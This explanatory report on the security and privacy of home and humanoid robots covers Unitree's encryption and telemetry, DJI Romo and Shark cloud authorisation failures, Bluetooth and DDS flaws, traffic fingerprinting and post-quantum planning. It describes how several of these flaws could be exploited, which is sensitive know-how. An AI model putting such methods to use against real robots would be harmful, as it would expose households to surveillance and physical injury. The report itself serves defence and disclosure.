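In September 2025 the robot-security company Alias Robotics published two studies of the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart and analysed its software. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) summarises the results and adds findings by two independent researchers.

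Unitree designed its own encryption for the G1's configuration files, which control the programs that run and the servers that the robot contacts. The outer layer used an established cipher, Blowfish, in the mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, with the same 128-bit key on every G1. Mayoral-Vilches recovered that key from the robot's software. The inner layer mixed the data with a predictable sequence of numbers whose starting value depended on each robot's hardware. After more than 500 attempts, he had not worked out how the robot derived that value, and he credits Unitree for this. His failure is weak evidence that the encryption is strong, because the starting value has only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can search. A standard method with a separate key for each robot would have been simpler and safer.

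Mayoral-Vilches still rated the G1's security B+ and called it probably the most elaborate he had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other robots may be less secure. In a comparison table, he lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, although he had found one himself.

The encryption also prevented owners from changing the server addresses or turning the connections off, because the addresses were in the encrypted files.

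When a robot opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the server's name to its public key. The robot checks the certificate to make sure that it has reached the maker's server and not an impostor. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found this check disabled in the Unitree robot's software for media streaming and chat, so the robot could have exchanged encrypted data with an impostor. The private key that the robot used to identify itself to Unitree was also in a file that every program on the robot could read.

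The robot sent telemetry to Unitree's servers every five minutes. The researchers read these messages by capturing them inside the robot just before encryption, which an ordinary owner could not do. Each message was about 4.5 kilobytes and listed battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, the position of each joint, the programs running, and memory and processor use. The researchers found no notice to the user and no way to opt out.

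Accounts differ on whether the robot also sent audio and video. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that captured samples show it doing so. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, says researchers have demonstrated that commercial robots can send such data covertly. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) says only that the telemetry could include it. Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among the transmissions in his summary, but in the shorter paper he and his colleagues write that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this".

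In a ten-minute capture, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, an average of about 2,900 bits a second. Compressed video at the camera's full resolution usually needs more than a million bits a second, and ordinary compressed speech needs several times what the robot sent. Mayoral-Vilches also gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 million bits a second. Sustained for ten minutes, those rates would add up to about 107 million bytes, roughly 500 times what he counted, so they may describe short bursts.

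The capture rules out continuous video to those two servers, but not an occasional photograph, since the status reports account for only about 14,000 of the 215,000 bytes. A third connection, for the chat function, could have carried transcripts of conversations. The robot also had software for streaming video to the cloud, though this doesn't show that the software was used.

The evidence of a risk inside the house is firmer. The G1 sent its internal messages, including sound, video and LiDAR data, over the local network without encryption, so any device on the same Wi-Fi in the woman's home could have picked them up.

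Unitree responded on 29 September 2025. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said that it had fixed most of the reported problems and that its robots work offline unless the user connects them. It said that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Most of the captured data fit the description "health status", though joint positions and heading fit it less well. Alias Robotics says the servers are in China. In *Insecure Humanoids*, it reports that it later checked Unitree's updates and found only minor fixes, and that the robots were still sending telemetry.

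Alias Robotics develops security software for robots, so it gains from alarming findings, and Unitree gains from reassuring ones. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review by the Czech research institute CIIRC CTU, finds the risk well documented but notes that nobody has replicated the results at scale across software versions. It recommends putting the robot on a separate network without direct internet access, behind a firewall that logs and limits outgoing data. Families rarely have such equipment, but many home routers offer a guest network that would at least separate the robot from their other devices. In July 2026 the US government banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

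### Signed updates and secure start-up

An intruder who can replace a robot's software can turn off every protection described so far, including face masking. Digital signatures prevent this. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves its offices, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. The robot can store the public key openly because that key can't create signatures.

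Encrypting an update does not reliably prevent forgery. The robot has to decrypt the update, so it must contain the key, and anyone who extracts a shared secret key can encrypt a forged update with it. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a weakness of this kind in Unitree's updates. Attackers could obtain the key material and alter an update, which a robot would then accept as genuine. As of 26 February 2026, the problem appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, but there was no public method for getting an altered update onto a robot without the owner's knowledge.

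The robot should also reject older versions of its software. An old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot needs a version counter that can only increase.

Secure start-up also checks the robot's software when the robot switches on. A small program stored permanently in the chip checks the signature of the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that moves the arms. If a check fails, the robot stops or loads a safe copy. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found no enforcement of these checks on the main computer of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, so an owner had no way to verify that the software was genuine.

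Secure start-up also lets the maker decide what may run on a robot someone else owns. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", and an owner couldn't do that if the robot accepts only the maker's software. One compromise is to let owners register their own key by pressing a button inside the casing, after which the robot erases its stored data. A visitor couldn't do this unnoticed, and a family could still remove telemetry it doesn't want.

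### Altered commands and altered maps

Many robots run on ROS 2, a set of open-source tools that lets a robot's programs exchange messages, such as camera images or instructions to turn a wheel. An optional security layer, SROS 2, gives each program a certificate, encrypts the messages and restricts which messages each program may send. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, describes how SROS 2 rejects unauthorised senders on the channels that control movement.

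A valid tag or signature doesn't show that a command is recent. Someone could record a genuine "open the medicine drawer" command in the morning and resend it at night. Each command therefore needs a counter or an expiry time in the part of the message that the tag or signature covers, so that the robot can discard old commands. Surve and colleagues describe using such time limits to keep stale commands from reaching a humanoid's motors.

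Stop commands are an exception, since a robot that rejects one because its clock is wrong may hurt someone. A physical stop button that cuts power to the motors avoids this problem, and anyone in the room can press it.

Tampering with a robot's data can injure people as well as expose their private information. Suppose a robot's route passes 20 centimetres from an occupied armchair. If an intruder shifts the map by 30 centimetres, the route can run 10 centimetres into the chair. The obstacle sensors should stop the robot, but they may miss an outstretched foot, and they can't be relied on if the intruder has changed their settings too. An intruder could also delete the top of the stairs or the no-go area around the bathroom from the map. Changing the force limit is more dangerous still in a robot that helps an 80-year-old stand up.

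A separate safety controller can limit a robot's speed and force regardless of what the main computer orders. It should be simple, and no message from the network should be able to change its limits. Cryptography can't replace this controller because it protects data only from the point where they enter the system as a message. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains that SROS 2 does not establish whether the data match the robot's physical surroundings. A correctly signed reading can therefore still be wrong if the sensor is faulty or has been spoofed.

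### Logs that show edits

The woman may want to know who watched her video last night. She can find out from a log only if nobody has edited it, and the people with the most reason to edit it often run the system.

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. In a chained log, the code for each entry also covers the code of the entry before it:

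hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 41 records that the maker's reviewer opened the camera at 02:10, and entry 42 records that he closed it at 02:25. If he later changes 02:25 to 02:11 to hide how long he watched, entry 42 no longer matches its code. If he recalculates that code, entry 43 fails, and so does every later entry.

He could recalculate the whole chain or cut off the last entries. To guard against this, the robot can send the latest code to the daughter's phone every hour. The phone stores a few dozen bytes that reveal nothing by themselves, and a rewritten history won't match them. The chain still can't show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it, or that the robot recorded every visit.

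Deleting an entry from a chained log breaks the chain. To avoid this, a designer can keep the details in a separate file and put only their hash in the log. The details need a random number added before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess a short record such as "fall: yes" and check the guess against the hash. When the robot deletes the details and the random number, the chain stays intact and the remaining hash is meaningless.

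### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Whoever holds the keys to encrypted data can read them, so encryption alone does not make data private, though a company may tell users that it does. The 2026 survey *SoK* cites work by Antonazzi and colleagues on robots that send pictures to an outside service for object detection. Even when the encrypted connection works as intended, the service receives more of the scene than the task requires.

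Someone without a key can also learn from the timing, size and direction of the messages. In *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), the encrypted traffic of a Nest home camera rose by orders of magnitude during live streaming and spiked when something moved in the room. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) reports distinct traffic signatures for several cleaning events in a real smart home, which could hint at when the occupants are out. In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, a bachelor's thesis, Burgiel (2025) used only encrypted wireless traffic, as a neighbour behind the wall might, to infer when people were sleeping, working or watching something, and roughly worked out the layout of the flat from signal strength.

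Someone who intercepts a robot arm's encrypted traffic may be able to tell what the arm is doing. In *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023) recorded the traffic of a Kinova arm, a type also used in healthcare, as it picked up an object, poured water, turned on a switch and pressed a key, 50 times each. Methods designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic identified between 26.5% and 71.5% of the actions, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then searched the traffic for patterns typical of single commands, such as closing the gripper, and used the number and spacing of these patterns to recognise the action. This raised accuracy to 97%.

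The figure comes from favourable conditions. The arm performed only four actions, the network had no interference, and the study assumed the attacker owned an identical robot. A household robot performs hundreds of actions, and Tang and colleagues didn't test whether their method could pick out one action among many unknown ones. They did vary the speed, path and object position in every recording, so the method was not just matching identical repeats.

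In *Can You Still See Me?*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) studied a small remote-controlled arm. Their neural network distinguished seven kinds of movement with about 60% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Accuracy became nearly perfect when they added network delays and packet loss, which is odd because interference usually makes recognition harder. The neural network may have learned features of the simulated connection that happened to coincide with particular movements, so the 60% figure is safer to rely on.

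Hiding these patterns while a robot is moving takes a lot of extra bandwidth. Tang and colleagues padded every packet to a multiple of 800 bytes, which added about 700% to the traffic and still left the attacker's accuracy at around 70%. Sending fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, with dummy packets filling the gaps, cut accuracy to 31% but used 478 times the bandwidth.

Hiding a fall alert takes much less data. The robot could send the daughter's phone an encrypted one-kilobyte message every minute, day and night, containing either "all well" or "fall", and an eavesdropper couldn't tell which. This would use about 1.4 megabytes a day and delay an alert by at most a minute. If she then opened the live video, the burst of traffic would be visible, but by then an eavesdropper would learn little more from it than from seeing an ambulance outside.

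### Computing on data the server can't read

Ordinary encryption protects data only until a computer has to work on them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the robot can read. It has usually been at least thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. If a fall detector takes 50 milliseconds per picture, a thousandfold slowdown makes that 50 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for a fall alert, but not for stopping a robot before it rolls over someone's foot. The encrypted pictures are also much larger than the originals, so sending them uses up the home's upload capacity. For now the method suits small, infrequent calculations, such as checking one medicine against a list.

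Protected hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose memory other programs, and ideally the server's owner, can't read. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, which a robot can check before sending a picture. On servers, it usually slows processing by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent. The family has to trust the chip's manufacturer, however, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The robot's own chip could protect stored keys and face templates in the same way. Mayoral-Vilches notes that the G1's main chip has a trusted execution environment, but that its maker documents the security boundaries poorly. For a home robot, it is usually cheaper to analyse the picture on board instead of sending it.

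### Recorded traffic and robots that last

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography with CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) notes that they named no algorithms. A robot maker therefore can't tell from the statement whether its products are affected.

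The NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Those computers threaten the public-key methods that devices use to agree on keys and sign software, but they pose much less of a threat to the encryption of the data itself.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematical basis of two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. Anthropic said the result lowers long-term confidence in these lattices but does not affect today's systems.

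A robot's video can be at risk before anyone breaks the encryption. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this matters. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to upgrade, and *z* the years until someone can break the current method. There is a problem if

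x + y > z

Suppose the woman's bedroom video should stay private for 20 years, the maker needs 4 years to upgrade its robots, and the encryption can be broken after 15. Video sent just before the upgrade should stay private until year 24, but it becomes readable 9 years too soon. Upgrading later can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Nobody knows *z*, the time until the encryption can be broken, and AI discoveries have made it harder to estimate. Few criminals are likely to store an unknown woman's video for 15 years, but an intelligence service might well keep recordings from a minister's house that long.

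Signatures have a different deadline because they only have to hold while the robot is in use. Nobody can forge an update in 2038 and install it on a robot in 2026. But a robot sold today might work for 12 years, and its start-up program may contain a public key that the maker can't replace. According to Matishak and Martin, a US executive order from June 2026 requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. The order doesn't bind makers of home robots, but a robot with a fixed, older signature key that lasted 12 years would still be in use seven years after the 2031 deadline.

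The NSA therefore recommends "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. To allow this, a robot needs a start-up program that accepts more than one kind of signature, and enough spare memory for larger keys. As a sensible precaution after the lattice result, makers can also combine an older and a newer method for agreeing on keys, so that an attacker has to break both. For software updates, they can use signatures built only on hash functions, which don't depend on lattices.

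Post-quantum signatures can add a lot of traffic when a robot receives commands constantly. A common one takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older signature. The fastest kind of command to the Kinova arm involved about 80 packets a second, and signing each packet would add roughly 2.1 million bits a second. The robot and its controller can instead use a signature once, when they connect, and protect each packet with a 16-byte tag, which adds about 10,000 bits a second.

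Buyers can ask about all this before they choose a robot. In November 2026, NSA (2026) joined Australian and US partners in publishing questions that organisations can ask their suppliers about post-quantum readiness. A care provider ordering 200 robots could also ask whether the maker can replace the key in the start-up program without replacing the robot.

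## Proving identity and limiting access

A robot can encrypt every message correctly and still send a woman's bedroom video to a stranger if the server in between accepts the stranger's request. To prevent this, the server needs both authentication, which checks who a user, device or server is, and authorisation, which checks what an authenticated user or device may do or see. At a hotel desk, a passport authenticates a guest, and the booking determines which room key the clerk hands over. A clerk who gave any guest with a genuine passport any key they asked for would be authenticating guests without checking which rooms they were authorised to enter.

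Passwords, certificates and tokens authenticate people and devices. A token is a string of characters that a server issues after a login and that the user's phone sends with each later request. In some of the largest robot exposures of 2026, the token or certificate was genuine, but the server never checked whether it covered the robot in question.

### A message broker and its two checks

A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so a phone in another town can't reach the robot directly. Instead, the phone and the robot both connect to a message broker, a server that relays messages. Many makers use a protocol called MQTT. Devices publish messages to named topics, and the broker passes them to each topic's subscribers (DroneXL, 2026). The older woman's robot, number 7421, might publish to "7421/alerts" and "7421/video" and subscribe to "7421/commands".

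When her daughter opens the app, her phone sends its token. The broker checks that the maker issued the token and that it hasn't expired, which establishes the account. The phone then requests "7421/video". The broker now has to tie that account to this robot, this data stream and this moment, and it can do so with a list of grants:

| Account | Action | Robot | Stream | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
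| Daughter | Receive | 7421 | Alerts | Always |
| Daughter | Receive | 7421 | Video | 08:00 to 20:00, and for 15 minutes after a fall alert |
| Carer | Receive | 7421 | Medicine list | 07:30 to 09:30 |

The rule for any request is then:

allow(u, a, r, s, t) = valid(u, t) AND granted(u, a, r, s, t)

Here *u* is the account, *a* the action, *r* the robot, *s* the stream and *t* the time. The term valid(u, t) is true if the account's token is genuine and unexpired, and granted(u, a, r, s, t) is true if a row of the list matches all five values.

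At 14:05 the daughter requests video from robot 7421. Her token is valid and the second row matches, so the broker sends the video. A minute later, someone who has borrowed her phone requests video from robot 7422, which is in a stranger's kitchen. The token is still valid, but no row links the daughter's account to 7422, so the broker refuses. It would also refuse the daughter video of her mother's bedroom at 23:30 on a night without a fall, and it would refuse the carer any video.

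A broker that checks only whether a user's credentials are valid, and not whether the user owns the robot, lets anyone who buys one robot reach all the others. If 7,000 customers own one robot each, the broker should permit 7,000 pairs of account and robot, but it permits 7,000 × 7,000, or 49 million.

The broker has to run this check itself, because a customer can write an app that skips the checks in the maker's app. It also has to keep checking after a stream has started. If the family dismisses the carer at 08:15 and deletes her row, a medicine list already open on her phone should close. If the broker misses the change, tokens that last 15 minutes limit how long she keeps access, provided the broker drops the connection when the token expires.

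### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, used an AI coding assistant to build an app for steering his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. The app presented his own robot's token to DJI's servers. According to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a copy of The Verge's report, roughly 7,000 robots in 24 countries responded to him as if he owned them.

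Azdoufal demonstrated this to a reporter from The Verge. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 messages, which included the rooms the robots were cleaning and the obstacles they had met. The reporter gave him the 14-digit serial number of a colleague's Romo. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the house. DJI had already cut off access to cameras and microphones. Azdoufal says he could use them before that, and that he tested this with a friend.

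According to DroneXL, DJI's broker had no access controls on individual topics, so any authenticated client could read everyone's topics. When the Romo launched in Europe, DroneXL had described the robot's local storage of room maps as privacy by design. Local storage gave little protection here, because the robots still sent out enough data to redraw the maps.

DJI replied that the robots' messages had always been encrypted with TLS in transit, while Azdoufal said that he could read everything. Both statements can be true, because TLS protected the messages only as far as the broker, which then passed them on to him. End-to-end encryption would have kept him from watching the video, but he could still have seen which robots were active.

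DJI says it found a "backend permission validation issue" in late January and corrected it with updates on 8 and 10 February. The first update did not reach every server. About half an hour before Azdoufal's demonstration, DJI sent The Verge a statement saying it had resolved the problem, and the company may have believed this. A permission check has to run on every server that accepts connections, because an intruder can get in through any server that lacks it.

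DJI's accounts of the harm also differ slightly. In its statement to The Verge, the company attributed nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "a handful of potential exceptions". In a later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI said it had found no evidence of misuse and that the Romo already held three security certifications, including one for the European consumer standard ETSI EN 303 645. Certifiers evidently didn't catch the flaw, perhaps because it was in a server's settings and not in the vacuum cleaner they examined.

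Azdoufal found that he could also view his own robot's video without its PIN, and an acquaintance in France watched his own Romo's camera before pairing the robot with his phone. Most likely, DJI's app enforced the PIN and the pairing but the server did not. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his findings.

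In October 2026 DJI added a Local Data Mode to the next model, the Romo 2, which can work offline (Wilmot, 2026, *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*). A robot that never connects to the broker can't expose anything through it, so staying offline is a stronger protection than a better permission check. Owners presumably can't control the robot from outside the home in this mode.

### A robot's own credentials

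Robots, like people, have to authenticate, and a maker can give either too many rights. A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum cleaner and extracted the certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that the certificate let its holder publish and subscribe for any Shark device in the same region, an area where Amazon groups its data centres. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) explains that SharkNinja had never restricted the certificate to the one device it identified.

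Anyone can buy a robot and open it, so a maker should assume that somebody will extract its credentials. Least privilege limits what that person gains. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) defines it as "granting only the minimum necessary access rights". A vacuum cleaner needs only to publish its own status and receive its own commands. Under that limit, a person who extracts the certificate can impersonate only a vacuum cleaner they already own. Amazon's system lets a maker apply the limit to a whole fleet with one rule that contains a placeholder for the connecting device's name.

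According to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), Tokay0 tested the flaw on two vacuum cleaners he had bought. He could use one to control the other and obtain its home map, its Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, live video. He also watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of which sent a reply linked to the command feature. These are counts of machines potentially within reach, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), the penetration tester Edwin Shuttleworth calls the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

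According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March 2026 but had not fixed the problem when tokay0 published it on 13 July, after the customary 90 days. The company patched its cloud on 20 July. Owners had nothing to install because the check runs on a server, but one mistake there exposes every robot at once.

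### Unitree's Bluetooth connection

Unitree's robots receive the name and password of the home Wi-Fi over Bluetooth during set-up. In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids shared the same built-in keys, according to IEEE Spectrum. The robots accepted anyone who had the keys as a legitimate user, so they couldn't distinguish an owner from a passer-by who had read the keys on the internet. They also ran commands hidden in the Wi-Fi settings they received, so an intruder could take full control of a robot, which could then take over others in Bluetooth range.

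The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. The researchers published their findings on 20 September, nine days before Unitree's statement about fixes. Makris was worried because Nottinghamshire police in Britain were testing a Go2, and he said they ignored his warning. People who meet a police robot dog on the street can't check its software, and they won't know to stay out of its Bluetooth range unless they have heard about the flaw.

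In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme disclosed further flaws in the education version of the G1. Each of these robots had its own key, which Unitree's cloud could unlock for the owner's app. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the cloud checked that a request came from a valid Unitree account, but not that the account owned the robot, so any customer could obtain the key to someone else's. The missing check removed much of the benefit of using separate keys instead of shared ones.

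Unitree added that check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. The G1 responded to initial Bluetooth requests from devices that had never paired with it. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, classifies this as missing authentication for a critical function. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a corrected version existed. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that on 1 September Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this.

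Laflamme says that an infected G1 could infect the next, but he tested this only with two robots in one room. Even a single compromised robot is a physical risk. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes his warning that an intruder could switch off the collision detection of a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), as well as listen and watch through it. Paganini also reports that Laflamme found the cooperation with Unitree close to ideal, a marked change from 2025.

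The German hackers' association CCC had already hosted a talk in December 2025 about a flaw in Unitree's cloud management. The speakers said the flaw let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. It is unclear whether this was the same missing check, but owners had reason to worry about the cloud service well before the following summer.

### Robots without a login

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an INCIBE advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without logging in, watch through the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator. An attacker on the network could also cut off the operator and keep them from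 regaining control. The advisory reports no solution.

The session flaw shows why a login at the start is not enough for a moving robot. The controller has to tie each command to the operator who currently has control, show that operator any other connections, and let them disconnect those connections. A robot that loses its operator should stop or hold still. An emergency stop need not come from the operator in control, though a physical button serves people nearby better than an open network command.

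| Case | Who could get in | Missing check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romo, February 2026 | Anyone with one robot's token | Whether the account may use this robot | On DJI's servers, 8 and 10 February |
| Shark, July 2026 | Anyone with one robot's certificate | Whether the certificate covers this robot | In the cloud, 20 July |
| Unitree G1 keys, August 2026 | Anyone nearby with a Unitree account | Whether the account owns this robot | In the cloud, July |
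| Unitree Bluetooth, September 2025 | Anyone nearby with the shared key | Who is connecting | Unitree announced fixes in September 2025 |
| Vision 60, 2026 | Anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi | Whether the user has logged in at all | None reported |

In the first three rows, which cover nearly all the machines involved, authentication worked but authorisation failed. Authentication gave no protection in the 2025 Unitree case, and the Vision 60 had no authentication.

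Some services use an obscure web address in place of either check. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) reported that the maker of a companion toy had stored photographs of children and short recordings at publicly accessible addresses. A long random address is hard to guess, but browsers save it, people forward it and the server can't identify who is using it. Azdoufal, who also found this exposure, could read 13 million conversations. He also rewrote one robot's memory, and it then told a reporter that her parents had died in a car accident. Services should therefore grant permission to read a robot's data separately from permission to change it, which very few accounts need.

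### Messages inside the robot

The programs on a ROS 2 robot normally find each other automatically, without a broker, through a messaging standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service). When a camera program starts, it announces itself on the network, and any other program with the same network number, which is 0 unless someone changes it, can subscribe to its pictures. An engineer can therefore plug in a laptop and immediately view the pictures from the robot's camera.

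SROS 2, the security layer of ROS 2, is off unless the robot's maker turns it on. While it is off, ROS 2 has no password, and a laptop on the same network can join as if it were part of the robot. If the older woman's robot shared its ROS 2 messages over her Wi-Fi, a visitor with the Wi-Fi password could watch the camera and send commands to the wheels.

With the security layer on, each program has its own keys and a signed permissions file, which lists the topics it may publish to or subscribe to and the dates between which the permissions apply. The navigation program can send wheel commands, for example, while the fall detector can only read the camera and send alerts. In the permissive setting, a program without keys still starts, unprotected, whereas the enforcing setting prevents it from starting. A maker using the permissive setting can therefore truthfully advertise that it has turned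 on security while a program it overlooked broadcasts without protection.

Leaving the security layer off is understandable, because someone has to create keys for each robot and sign new permissions whenever a program gains a topic, and encrypting large camera streams takes processing time. If the whole robot runs on one computer, a simpler measure is to confine the messages to that computer. Larger robots often have several computers, which can share a private internal network instead.

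Unitree's Go2 robot dog also uses DDS. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, reports that version 1.1.7 of its software accepted DDS messages without a login and that an intruder on the network could use them to run programs with full control. Unitree confirmed the finding within weeks. A later version hid the DDS channels on the consumer model but kept them on the education version. Laflamme expects Unitree to leave them there because its education customers need that access to write their own programs. That reason is fair for a robot in a laboratory with its own network, but it doesn't justify leaving the channels open on one that meets children in a school.

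SROS 2 grants permissions to programs, not to people, so it can't stop a permitted program from acting on the wrong person's instructions. A robot often has a gateway program that turns instructions from a phone into internal messages. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a gateway on the G1 that passed messages from the network into DDS without authentication. Even with SROS 2 on, the gateway would have needed permission to send those messages, so a stranger could still have used it to send them. The gateway has to check the person's identity and role while the robot still has that information.

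### What a list of flaws can show

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group of hackers connected with the DEF CON conference, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the database's first figures, based on data up to 16 November. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user. A fix was confirmed for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect people's physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of attacks.

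The figures count reported flaws, so they don't show that two thirds of robots are open to anyone on the network. Nobody knows how many flaws researchers have missed. Each flaw counts once, whether it affects a laboratory prototype or a million vacuum cleaners. The count also depends on which robots researchers choose to examine. Mayoral-Vilches, who studied the G1's encryption and telemetry, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A maker with no entries may build secure robots, or researchers may not have examined them because they sell for, say, $200,000 and customers are forbidden to open them.

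The 65.5% is probably also inflated because people who look for flaws prefer ones that work remotely without a password, which are more serious and earn larger rewards. Flaws that require tools and several hours of work get less attention, and only 8 of the 1,134 records in the whole database needed physical contact with the hardware.

The figure for fixes may understate how many flaws have been repaired and overstate how well robots are protected. A missing confirmation doesn't prove that a flaw remains. In late August, for example, the G1's cloud was already repaired, but its firmware was in doubt. CVE, the standard numbering system for flaws, doesn't show whether a flaw has been fixed. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an earlier list of this kind, quotes the CVE programme's explanation that its entries contain no information on risk, impact or fixes. Whoever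 compiles the figure therefore has to search makers' announcements, and some makers announce little. Even a confirmed fix protects only the robots whose owners have installed it.

The security firm VicOne helped to build the database, and researchers from its laboratory organise the community's hacking village, according to CTFtime, a calendar of hacking competitions. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, VicOne also assigns CVE numbers for robots within a defined scope. Its specialists know the field, but they have a commercial interest in robots looking dangerous. Because the database is open, others can at least check its counts.

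Individual records are more useful than percentages to someone choosing a robot. A care home can look up a model, see which versions a flaw affects and check whether the maker responded to the researcher. The records also help designers see which mistakes recur. The database does not show whether robots in general are becoming safer, because a rise in reports could come from worse robots or from more people examining them.

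### Owner, partner, child and carer

A server can check every grant correctly and still give access to someone who should not have it, because the grants come from whoever set up the robot. That is often the person who bought it or who is best with phones. Many devices have just one account for the household, so everyone who knows the password has full control, and the log doesn't record who did what because every entry reads "owner".

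Separate roles are better. For a couple with a child, an elderly parent who has moved in and a carer who visits, they might look like this:

| Person | Commands | Remote view | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adult who lives there | All tasks | Shared rooms, with an announcement | Own room, own data, list of who has access |
| Child | Harmless tasks | None | Can keep the robot out of their own room |
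| Carer | Care tasks, during visits | None | Can pause the camera during washing and dressing |
| Relative elsewhere | None | Alerts, and video after a fall | None |
| Anyone in the room | Stop | None | Can see who is connected |

The last row needs no authentication because the robot doesn't have to identify who presses the stop button. The 1995 Dutch report on privacy technologies made a similar point about access control in general. Spoken commands are harder, because a robot that limits which commands a child can give has to identify the speaker. It could store a voice profile of everyone in the house, which adds to the personal data it holds, or it could let anyone give harmless commands and require a physical token to open the medicine drawer. For most homes the token is simpler and more private.

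The partner's row changes what the buyer gets. Suppose a man buys the robot, creates the account and uses it to control his wife. He watches her from work, checks when she leaves and who visits, and speaks to her through the robot. Each of his requests meets the broker's condition because his token is valid and his grants exist. The system fails because it let him write those grants himself.

A designer can make it harder for one resident to use the robot to spy on another. Each adult resident gets an equal account, and no one can single-handedly remove another resident or reduce their rights. The robot announces every remote viewer by name, and no setting turns the announcement off. Any resident can end a remote session by pressing a button on the robot. Some honest owners will dislike the announcement because they want to watch for burglars silently, but they can use a fixed camera by the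 front door, which can't follow anyone into the bedroom.

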